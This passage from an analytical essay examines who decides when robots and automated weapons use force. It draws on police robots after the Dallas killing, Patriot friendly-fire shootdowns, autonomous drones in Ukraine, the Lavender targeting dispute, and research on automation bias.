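In the warehouse, the operator of a teleoperated robot can look at the person before using force, which the dog's handler usually can't do. People disagree about how well she can see the situation. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, argued after Dallas that remote officers lack the all-round awareness that comes from using several senses, so they are more likely to misread a scene and hit the wrong person. Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, expects that in the near future good sensors will instead let an operator see and hear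 far more than an officer at the scene, and that courts may accept this as making up for the senses she lacks.

Both could be right about different mistakes. The Dallas robot's camera had a 26-times optical zoom, according to CNN. A lens like that can show whether a man across the warehouse is holding a gun or a torch. But while zoomed in, it shows almost nothing else, so the operator could easily miss the cleaner behind the next shelf. If the robot carries a bomb rather than a gun, the explosion could kill him.

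Distance also changes the argument for using force immediately. Under the *Graham* test, American courts give officers a lot of leeway for split-second decisions in tense situations. An operator in another room is in no danger from the suspect. Sinclair concludes that the operator can't claim self-defence but can still act to protect other people. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor, points out in Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions* that the law assumes humans are making decisions about immediate threats to people. She asks what reasonable force by robot would look like when the police are far away.

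The Dallas case doesn't settle this, because officers there were in danger for as long as the standoff lasted, holding a hallway behind thin walls. Thompson reports that Borchardt parked a less famous robot in the hallway as a sentry, so that the team could watch its camera from further back and get an extra second or two of warning if Johnson came out. This made waiting a little safer, but police used a different robot that same night to end the standoff.

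People draw opposite conclusions from this. Welinder, writing for a Stanford law centre, suggests that robots may make threats less immediate and so reduce the need for deadly force. In the same year as the Dallas killing, Los Angeles County deputies used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker, according to a survey by Isaacs and colleagues. An essay on the politics blog Duck of Minerva also argues that an operator does not need to shoot first to protect herself, but raises the concern that police who could deliver tear gas by robot may still choose to kill.

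The ACLU's main worry is that robots will make it too easy to use force. Police face little risk when they send a robot, so they may use one where they would never have sent an officer. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, also worries that officers may be more willing to hurt someone they see on a screen than someone in front of them.

Welinder's argument is about how often police use force per confrontation and the ACLU's is about the total, so both can be right. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that police use force in 10 of every 100 confrontations, and robots let them halve that rate. If robots also tempt them into 300 confrontations instead of 100, they will use force 15 times rather than 10.

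There is hardly any evidence on either. The Policing Project found no second killing by robot in the United States after Dallas. That is mildly reassuring, but few police forces have had armed robots. Dogs are probably the closest precedent, since they also let officers keep their distance, and the hospital figures for Los Angeles dog handlers give the ACLU's position some support.

### San Francisco and Axon

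In 2022, San Francisco's police asked the city for permission to kill with robots in emergencies. Residents learned about the robots only because a new state law made police disclose their military equipment, according to the ACLU article *It's Simply Too Dangerous to Arm Robots* (Stanley, 2022). The police said they had no plans to put guns on the robots but might use them to deliver explosives, as Dallas police had done. The Board of Supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3, with an amendment that let only a few senior officers make the decision. About a week later, after protests, the board reversed itself and banned lethal use for the time being.

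The policy kept a person in charge of every step, since a senior officer would have authorised the force and an operator would have delivered it. The protesters still rejected it because they didn't trust the police to make these decisions, so their objection can't have been mainly about machines making them.

Much the same thing happened at Axon, which makes the Taser. In June 2022, shortly after a school massacre in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced it would develop a drone carrying a Taser to stop mass shootings, with a human making each decision to fire. Most of its ethics board had already advised against a much smaller police trial. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

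Sinclair notes that Axon, then called Taser International, had already formed an alliance in 2007 to put Tasers on a ground robot. Isaacs and colleagues report that Axon still considers the drone an option and has bought a company whose drones can fire five bangs of 165 decibels each. The seller calls this a "sound distraction system", which understates how loud it is. A handgun shot is about 140 decibels, so each bang has roughly 18 times the sound pressure of a gunshot ($10^{25/20} \approx 18$).

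### What police and security firms deploy

Most robots in everyday police use carry no weapon, and what their software automates is mainly movement and detection.

| System | What the software does | What a person does | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb-disposal robot | Little or nothing | Steers it and triggers any charge | None by design |
| Robot dog | Balances, walks, avoids obstacles | Chooses where it goes | None, under the leading maker's terms |
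| Drone sent to emergency calls | Steadies the flight, can follow a set route | Controls it and briefs officers | Normally none |
| Patrol robot | Follows its route, flags set events | Decides how to respond | None |
| School-security drone | Steadies the flight | Pilots it and fires | Pepper spray, ramming |

Police in Chula Vista, California, began launching drones from the roof of their headquarters in 2018. Operators fly them to emergency calls, and officers can watch the video on their phones before they arrive. The city had sent drones to more than 16,000 calls by 2023, and many other American police forces have since copied the programme. These drones apply no force, but their video can affect how officers judge a threat. If a caller reports a man with a gun and the video shows an umbrella, the drone may prevent a shooting. If the image is blurred, officers could mistake the umbrella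 for a gun.

Patrol robots automate a little more of the decision. Some have software that raises an alert when it detects a person in a restricted area. At the warehouse, it would correctly raise an alert for either the robber or the cleaner, and a guard who treated the alert as a sign of danger would be making that judgment himself. New York tested a patrol robot in the Times Square subway station, then retired it in early 2024.

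Robot dogs have caused more controversy than their abilities would explain. New York's police ended a trial early in 2021 because of public opposition, although nobody had proposed arming the robot. Police in Honolulu used a robot dog to scout homeless encampments. Boston Dynamics, which made it, forbids customers to arm its robots and says it will revoke the licence of anyone who does. A rival, Ghost Robotics, has shown a rifle-carrying robot dog, which it markets to the military.

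Armed drones for schools have come closest to routine use of force. Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company, keeps drones in boxes inside school buildings. When staff raise the alarm, its pilots fly them at the attacker from a remote control centre, and can pepper-spray or ram him. Florida's legislators funded a trial in 2025. A company employee, not software, picks the target. That employee may never have set foot in the school, and must use a camera on a fast-moving drone to tell a gunman from a teacher who has just taken his gun away.

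Some police drones abroad carry weapons too. Sinclair describes the Skunk, a South African riot-control drone that can hold 4,000 paintballs, pepper balls or solid plastic balls. It can fire up to 80 a second, so an operator who notices a mistake one second late could already have fired 80.

### Sentry guns and the spoken challenge

Fixed sentry guns automate more of the sequence than any of these robots. The best known is South Korea's SGR-A1, which a Samsung company developed in the 2000s for the border with North Korea. It combines a machine gun with cameras, and nobody seems to dispute that it detects and tracks people automatically.

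Whether the gun can fire on its own is less clear. Press reports have described an automatic mode. But in 2010 a spokesman for the manufacturer said the gun could watch automatically but not fire automatically at what it detected. Both may be true if engineers built a mode that the army doesn't use. Reitinger calls a sentry gun that fires at anything moving "out of the loop", a label that would fit this gun only if the automatic mode exists and someone switches it on.

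The evidence for the voice challenge also comes mainly from press accounts. They say that anyone who comes within about ten metres of the gun must give a password, and that a wrong answer can lead to an alarm, rubber bullets or live fire. There appears to be no public record of the gun shooting anyone after such an exchange.

Even if it works as described, a password shows whether someone belongs there, not whether he is dangerous. A North Korean soldier who walks south to defect doesn't know the password, while an infiltrator may have learned it.

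Police challenges have a similar weakness. Sara Lowry, the woman whom a police dog bit in her San Diego office, had slept through one. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people found in closed buildings are dangerous, that 90% of those ignore a challenge, and that 25% of the harmless people also fail to respond because they are asleep, deaf, frightened or wearing headphones. These figures are invented, but they aren't outlandish. The chance that someone who fails to respond is dangerous is then

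$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.25} = \frac{0.18}{0.38} \approx 0.47$$

So a robot that used force on everyone who failed the challenge would hit a harmless person slightly more often than a dangerous one. The challenge is still worth making because it gives 60 of the 80 harmless people a chance to identify themselves, but failing it is a poor reason to shoot someone.

### Can a robot recognise a threat?

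Anyone who builds a robot that may use force on people has to specify in advance what counts as a threat and what counts as surrender. In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro (2016) calls this the "deadly design problem". A robot might learn to recognise raised hands, but most cases are harder. Almost any object can be a weapon, and a toy gun can look exactly like a real one. Police shot one deaf man for disobeying spoken orders after he had tried to tell them he was deaf.

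There is also no agreed human standard on the use of force for a robot to copy. Asaro recalls the trial of the Los Angeles officers who beat Rodney King in 1991. Experts went through the video frame by frame and interpreted a movement of King's ankle as a sign that he meant to get up and fight, though it could equally have been a reaction to the blow. A robot trained on those experts' labels would classify flinching as a threat, but training it on the public's labels would lead to classifications that conflict with the judgment of the police using it. American rules on force also differ between states and cities, and Asaro argues that many fall below international human rights standards, so a designer who followed local rules could still build an unlawful robot.

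In the warehouse example, this is a strong argument against a robot that picks its own target. The cleaner might shout in surprise and reach for his identity card, and either action could match part of a threat profile. Better software wouldn't help much with the card, because reaching for a card and reaching for a pistol are the same movement until the hand comes out, and police officers also mistake one for the other.

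Asaro's conclusion is broader than this argument supports. He asks researchers to stop designing any robot that uses violent force on people, which would include teleoperated ones. But a teleoperated robot doesn't need to recognise a threat, because its operator does that. To rule out teleoperated robots too, he needs a further argument, such as the ACLU's claim that distance makes force too easy to use.

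### Rules for the warehouse

Sinclair would permit much more. His main principle is that the more a robot decides for itself, the less lethal its weapon may be. If a human operator decides when to use force, he thinks the robot may reasonably use any force an officer could, including deadly force. A fully autonomous robot could carry a Taser or pepper spray, but not a gun. He would also bar high-flying surveillance drones from using force and let ground robots patrol only with a human partner.

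Sinclair's rule for teleoperated robots works fairly well in the warehouse if the camera lets the operator see who is there. His rule for autonomous robots would let the robot fire a Taser at the cleaner. He assumes that the robot's sensors and software would be at least as good as a patrol officer's judgment, which Asaro doubts. Sinclair also suggests safeguards, such as programming the robot to do nothing unless every condition for force is met, and letting its partner interrupt it.

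Police would use an autonomous robot with a Taser much as they already use dogs. It would choose its own target, usually injure rather than kill, and work beside an officer who might be able to call it off. The record of dog bites is one guide to how this might turn out, and it is not very encouraging. Sinclair would impose strict civil liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, but only for an autonomous robot's lethal errors, so a cleaner who was tasered by mistake and survived would not benefit.

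The Policing Project instead proposes a moratorium under which police could not arm a robot against people, even with less-lethal weapons, use one in a way likely to injure someone, or threaten anyone with it. The moratorium would last at least until more research exists, and perhaps until a task force has studied the question, partly because American police face so little effective oversight. The project's model rules also require human operators to decide where a robot goes and how it deals with people, though software may steer it around obstacles. Every command must be logged automatically. Only a human operator may hold a conversation through the robot, and the operator must give their name and police force.

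Under these rules, the teleoperated robot could search the warehouse, find the cleaner and let an officer talk to him, which would settle the matter without anyone getting hurt. A recorded warning would be lawful, but an automated demand for a password probably wouldn't. If the robot found the robber, it couldn't block his way out or pretend to be armed. Officers would know where he was and could surround the building, which is most of what they need. The hard case is a robber who starts shooting at the cleaner, because the robot would have to film the attack without intervening.

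The ACLU has moved towards supporting a complete ban. In 2016 it accepted that killing by remote control might be appropriate in extraordinary situations like the one Dallas police described. By 2022, the ACLU's Jay Stanley wanted to prohibit robots from using any force on people, including pushing or nudging them. He calls the emergencies that supporters imagine "movie-plot scenarios", which make up a tiny share of police uses of force. If emergencies were exempt, police would decide what counts as one, and he notes that over 98% of police shootings since 2013 had led to no criminal charges.

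Dallas was a real case, though, and a ban would have left its police to keep waiting in that hallway or send someone down it. With one such case since robots became common in bomb squads, that drawback looks small next to the risk of routine misuse, but particular officers would have faced it. The ban has to cover how police use robots as well as which ones they buy, because Stanley would let them keep ordinary bomb-disposal robots, and Borchardt's team turned one into a weapon with a pound of explosive and a library book.

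Local law has sometimes been more permissive. Asaro reports that a North Dakota bill on police drones originally prohibited all weapons, but legislators amended it before it passed in 2015 to let police use "non-lethal" ones, including Tasers and tear gas. Most of these proposals are also written for police. The Policing Project's moratorium applies to "policing agencies", so even if a city adopted it in full, a security company's pilot could still spray someone in a school corridor with a drone that police weren't allowed to fly.

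## Who decides in military weapons that find their own targets?

Police have so far kept armed robots under an operator's direct control, but armies already use weapons that can attack without it. The Patriot, an air-defence system that the US Army introduced in 1984, can fire without a human order. In Ukraine, both sides now routinely fly drones that finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot. Most such weapons fit one of four arrangements, which differ in who judges that a particular object or person is a threat.

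| Arrangement | Who judges the particular target | What a person does | If that person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence in automatic mode | Software, subject to a veto | Watches, and can halt the attack | It fires |
| Loitering munition or drone that hunts for a type of target | Software | Picks the area and the type before launch | It attacks whatever matches |
| Drone with target lock | Operator | Marks one target on the video | No attack before the lock; the attack continues after it |
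| Software that proposes targets | Officially, whoever approves the proposal | Approves or rejects | No attack |

The weapons in the first and last rows can be very similar in practice, even though one fires unless somebody objects and the other waits until somebody agrees. Someone who approves nearly every proposal within seconds contributes about as much to the decision as a supervisor who never objects.

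### A target or a type of target

An operator who marks a lorry on her screen has made a judgement about that lorry. A commander who sends a drone to search a road for military lorries has allowed it to attack anything there that its software classifies as a military lorry. He can't know which lorry it will attack or who will be standing next to it.

The size of the area therefore matters much more in the second case. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian lorry in 100 for a military one (an invented figure). If the drone scans a road with 300 civilian lorries on it, the software would misidentify about three on average, and the chance of at least one mistake is about 95% ($1 - 0.99^{300}$) if the errors are independent. An operator who marks a single lorry can also be wrong, but she makes only one judgement.

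A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is the best-documented recent example of a machine selecting its own target. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, describes how Russian operators launched about six small drones, with no radio link back, towards a petrol station 14 km from the front. One drone's software then selected a target, most likely the propane tanks. But the drone missed and hit the side of a block of flats, where it blew up close to people who had taken shelter. A 19-year-old accounting student and two men died of their injuries.

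The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes drones that carried cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. Inside two of them, Ukrainian investigators found an unencrypted minicomputer, a model that sells for as little as $249. They could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code specifying what the drone had been trained to attack. Ukraine is a party to the war, but this is fairly strong physical evidence that no pilot chose the tanks. The targeting system was experimental, so it may not be typical of Russian drones.

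People did choose the petrol station, and the three victims died because the drone missed, which can happen with any weapon. The arrangement removed the chance for someone watching the video to see people sheltering and turn the drone away, though a Russian pilot might not have done so. According to the Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, residents now hang plastic sheets at an angle over gas tanks, hoping that the software won't recognise the shape.

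### How a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado

*Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on the Patriot missile system, much of that time for the US Army. The Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower down, where objects are easier to misidentify, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. It changed that instruction in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step.

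During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) show that, formally, a tactical control officer still identified the target and decided whether to engage it, and an assistant fired the missile.

Late on 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and hit the Tornado, killing both men aboard instantly.

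The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which found eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many models available worldwide rather than the threat from Iraq, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The air-defence crew had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

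The crew also lacked information that might have made them doubt the symbol. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. Nobody had loaded the codes for an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used, and the limited communications probably made those codes harder to get. The crew could still query the encrypted signal, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show.

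According to the summary, the crew launched the missile, so it doesn't seem to have fired automatically because nobody objected. The summary lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, but this refers to the battery being cut off from headquarters. The crew authorised the shot, but whoever wrote the classification criteria had already made most of the threat judgement.

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. It found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the jet's transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF inquiry agreed that a working transponder would have prevented the shooting. But it also found that the rules of engagement weren't robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft if its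 transponder failed.

### An order to get ready that fired a missile

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley writes that batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April, the system displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the predicted point, it switched on its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

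Central Command's account is different. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery did too. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

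The two accounts may disagree less about the order than they seem to, because bringing the launchers to ready was in effect an order to fire. They do disagree about whether the radars misidentified a real jet or showed a missile that did not exist. If interference caused the false tracks at both batteries, the second report was hardly independent confirmation of the first.

The commanders had added a human decision to an automatic weapon, but they used a switch that already had another purpose. If Hawley is right about what the director meant, this was a clear failure of human control, because the director made that decision without knowing it. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley thought unfair. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

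### Why so rare an error was so serious

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending, and none caused any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same skies. The two mistaken shootings look very different depending on the comparison:

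$$\frac{2}{41{,}000} \approx 0.005\% \text{ of sorties} \qquad\qquad \frac{2}{9+2} \approx 18\% \text{ of engagements}$$

A crew that heard the first figure would reasonably trust the system. When a hostile symbol appears, however, the second figure is the relevant one, and it means almost one engagement in five was a mistake. The Board thought the largely automatic protocol was designed for heavy missile attacks and recommended giving operators more control.

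Giving operators more control only helps if they have the skill to use it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, so their skill at keeping track of other aircraft had declined. Hawley adds that the Army reduced its crews' training and experience after 1991. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

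After the second shooting, the Air Force banned Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft but made the Patriot nearly useless, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after the ban.

After a friendly-fire shootdown in Kuwait in 2026, many suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot air defence system, but anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. An investigation was still pending when the article was published, so the incident isn't yet good evidence about automated air defence.

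### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, jamming is the main reason for handing part of an attack to software. Radio noise often cuts the link between pilot and drone just before impact. With machine vision, the drone stores an image of the target and keeps steering towards it, even if the target moves, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Soldiers call this function "target lock". In El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says it also helps because some drones communicate by satellite, and a steep dive can break the connection even without jamming.

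In an attack near the village of Borysivka, described in VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, people chose the target and the drone completed the strike on its own. A reconnaissance drone had seen signs of a Russian drone crew moving into abandoned warehouses. Jamming brought down two ordinary drones sent after them. The third drone, a Bumblebee, could lock onto a target. The navigator compared its video with a map and confirmed the building, and the pilot locked on and flipped a switch. The Bumblebee dived, lost all contact, and hit the outer wall. It isn't clear whether it hurt anyone.

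People judged the threat here, although from indirect signs. The software only had to keep the drone aimed at the same building. The drawback was that nobody could have called the drone off in its last seconds if a farmer had walked out.

Evidence from both sides supports the basic claim. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a soldier says his unit couldn't have hit a particular tank without the extra guidance. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed that Russians intercepted, in which a drone stays locked on its target after the signal fails.

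The target lock can still fail. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian pilot quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms* calls AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that works poorly against moving vehicles. The technology has probably improved since those reports. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 on short-range Ukrainian drones and 2026 on mid-range ones.

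Other claims come from sources with a commercial or military interest in them. The Bumblebee's manufacturer says the drone had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, but that could mean from 10 to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* reports Ukraine's account of Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases. Ukraine says that it hit 41 aircraft, and that some drones that lost their signal followed a planned route and set off their warheads automatically when they detected a target.

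| Reported function | Evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Drone holds a lock after losing contact | Soldiers on several fronts, intercepted video | Well established |
| Drone picks an object at a site people chose | Wreckage and code from Zaporizhzhia | Probable, from one side's investigators |
| Warheads set off automatically in Spiderweb | Ukrainian government | Official claim |
| Drones hunted and killed soldiers in 2024 | One drone developer | Unconfirmed |

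### When the operator only picks the area

The ministry says that a human decides to use AI guidance. That is a weaker assurance than saying a human picks the target, because a commander who sends a drone into a valley to find its own target has also decided to use AI guidance.

Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage, but an expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a weapon to an area, where it searches for and identifies the target on its own. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), the ministry describes long-range drones that recognise military equipment during the final approach. This is much like target lock if the drone is only finding a vehicle that someone has already picked from a photograph. If it can attack any vehicle of the right kind, it belongs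 in the second row of the table, with the weapons that search for a type of target.

Software can also weaken the operator's judgement before the weapon locks onto a target. A soldier quoted in Мартищенко's *Знайшов* says that the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away and mark it with a square before the pilot notices it. The pilot who then presses the button may be approving a target she can't make out herself.

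Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that around mid-2024 ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. The Bulgarian article *Украински AI*, relaying a New Scientist report, notes that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building an interceptor battery of 64 drones. He therefore has some interest in being believed. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says Kyiv has not confirmed his account and probably won't.

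The journal suggests that this would be the first publicly reported use of its kind. But a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had pursued retreating fighters with drones including the Kargu-2, which could attack without a link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that any of those drones had picked its own target or killed anyone. A video of an explosion doesn't show who chose the target, which is a problem in both cases. Anews, a Turkish news site, points out that public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

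### Software that proposes targets

When software only proposes targets, a person always decides whether to strike. The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system of this kind, is about how much that person checks. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They said officers did this even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

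If these figures are right and apply to the whole list, one person could have approved every name in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, and about 3,700 of the people listed weren't militants by the army's own standard. Checking the target's sex would catch a mistake only if the software had marked a woman. On this account, the officer approved Lavender's assessment of who was a threat without making a separate one.

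The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal conditions. It has publicly described another system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), as software that recommends targets for analysts to review.

The two sides agree that a person approved each strike but disagree about what the approval involved. Records of how long analysts spent and how often they said no would largely settle the dispute, but neither side has published any. The officers' accounts are detailed and go against their own army's interest, so they deserve considerable weight, but six people can't establish what happened on every shift. The Patriot crew had only a minute because they thought a missile was coming at them. If officers really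 spent 20 seconds on men whom the software had marked, the time pressure came from the army's demand for targets.

Less is known about the 2026 war with Iran. Small Wars Journal says that AI-assisted targeting was used there, and that under current American concepts, AI may help to detect, identify or prioritise targets while a human makes the final decision. This describes how US forces are meant to work, but not how much time anyone had for those decisions or how many proposals they rejected.

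### Surrendering to a machine

The law of war forbids attacking someone who clearly shows an intention to surrender. A person can do this within a second or two and still look the same to software that recognises soldiers by their shape or clothing.

People have surrendered to machines for decades. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Kuwait's Faylaka Island signalled their surrender to a drone that an American battleship was using to aim its guns. In May 2023, a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. According to the Wall Street Journal, the drone's crew dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked to the Ukrainian lines. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. By its account, when a robot carrying explosives approached, the soldiers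 held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender.

In each case, a person watching a video feed recognised the surrender. There seems to be no documented case of software recognising a surrender and calling off its own attack.

A person's chance to surrender differs across the four arrangements. Surrender hardly arises when a Patriot is aimed at missiles. An officer approving proposed targets from a list can't see a surrender unless someone looks at the target again before the strike. A drone pilot can respond to a surrender until the link fails. After that, a man who climbs out with his hands up from a vehicle the drone has locked onto is probably too late. Surrendering does nothing to stop a drone that is set to search for people and destroy whatever it finds. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* gives "person" as an example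 of the categories that developers train such software to recognise. To spare people who surrender, the software would also have to recognise when a person has stopped being a lawful target.

Colonel Markus Reisner of the Austrian army doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy, and points out that a human pilot can hesitate or change his mind at the last moment. Human pilots can also see a surrender and attack anyway, but the law requires them to spare someone who is surrendering whether or not they feel merciful. The more practical problem is that if a machine has no link to a person, no one can call off its attack when someone surrenders.

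### The military case for delegation

Armed forces have good reasons for wanting machines to do more, and speed is the easiest to defend. Nobody can direct every step of an attack on an incoming ballistic missile, and the Air Force's ban showed what happens if crews must ask first. But the Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited, so a fast decision can be worse even when time is short. Speed is a good reason to automate fire against missiles when few friendly aircraft are around, but it does little to justify automating an attack on a lorry on a road.

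Jamming is a good reason to let a drone finish an attack that a person has already chosen, but it doesn't justify letting the drone choose the target. In some cases the operator can keep the link, because both sides also fly drones on fibre-optic cables, which radio noise can't jam. Cables limit a drone's range, though, and a weapon that flies hundreds of kilometres may be out of contact by the time it arrives. Commanders can still give it a specific building to hit. They need to let it search for a type of target only when the target moves, which is also when they know least about what will be near the target.

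Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia, so it hopes that one operator could run several drones at once. This would probably work, but an operator watching eight screens has less attention for judging each threat, so some of the labour saved would be attention taken from those judgements.

The moral argument for these weapons is that they may make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a soldier would shoot first. People do make mistakes under pressure. The Defense Science Board lists a third friendly-fire incident from 2003, in which an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

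The Patriot fits Arkin's view poorly, however. Its software had no fear, but its makers had given it criteria that classified a landing jet as an attack on the battery, and the crew fired in self-defence because of what it displayed. Designers can make a machine cautious by having it wait, but they can also make it incautious. Developers also claim that their machines are precise, but a drone that hits a propane tank more accurately than a pilot could is no better at judging whether anyone should hit it.

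Small Wars Journal expects competition to matter more than any of these arguments, because once one army benefits from removing people from the decision, others will feel forced to follow. This prediction may well be right, but it doesn't show that the machines make better decisions. To find out whether they make fewer mistakes than soldiers, someone would need records of what they attacked and what they identified it as. The journal warns that a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could tell what the drones had been looking for only because the computers weren't encrypted.

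## Do people overrule a machine that is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice or action without checking it enough. It causes two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when the patrol robot in the warehouse labels the cleaner as armed and the guard draws his gun, although the video shows a mop. An error of omission is missing something because the machine didn't flag it. If the robot raises no alert about the robber behind the pallets, the guard may never look at that part of the picture.

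People also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. A good supervisor therefore has to overrule the machine when, and only when, it is wrong.

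### Why people stop checking

Checking takes effort, and when a machine is nearly always right, checking seldom finds an error. Suppose a reviewer gets 40 alerts a day and one in 200 is wrong (invented figures). She will get about one wrong alert in a five-day week, and if she approves everything without looking, she will be right 99.5% of the time. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

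Making a machine more accurate can therefore prevent fewer mistakes than expected. If engineers cut a machine's wrong alerts from 20 to 5, but reviewers catch only 30% of them instead of 80%, the number that get through falls only from 4 to 3.5 on average.

People also check a machine less when they have too much to do or, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, too little time. A guard with too many video feeds to study looks at the ones the software flags. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, cite older research suggesting that people who monitor a machine instead of making the decisions themselves can lose track of the situation and find it harder to step in.

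### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments closest to a decision to use force. In the first, 135 students each took part in 12 simulated drone missions. On each mission, the student saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol that marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The student said which symbol it had carried, heard whether a robot agreed, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

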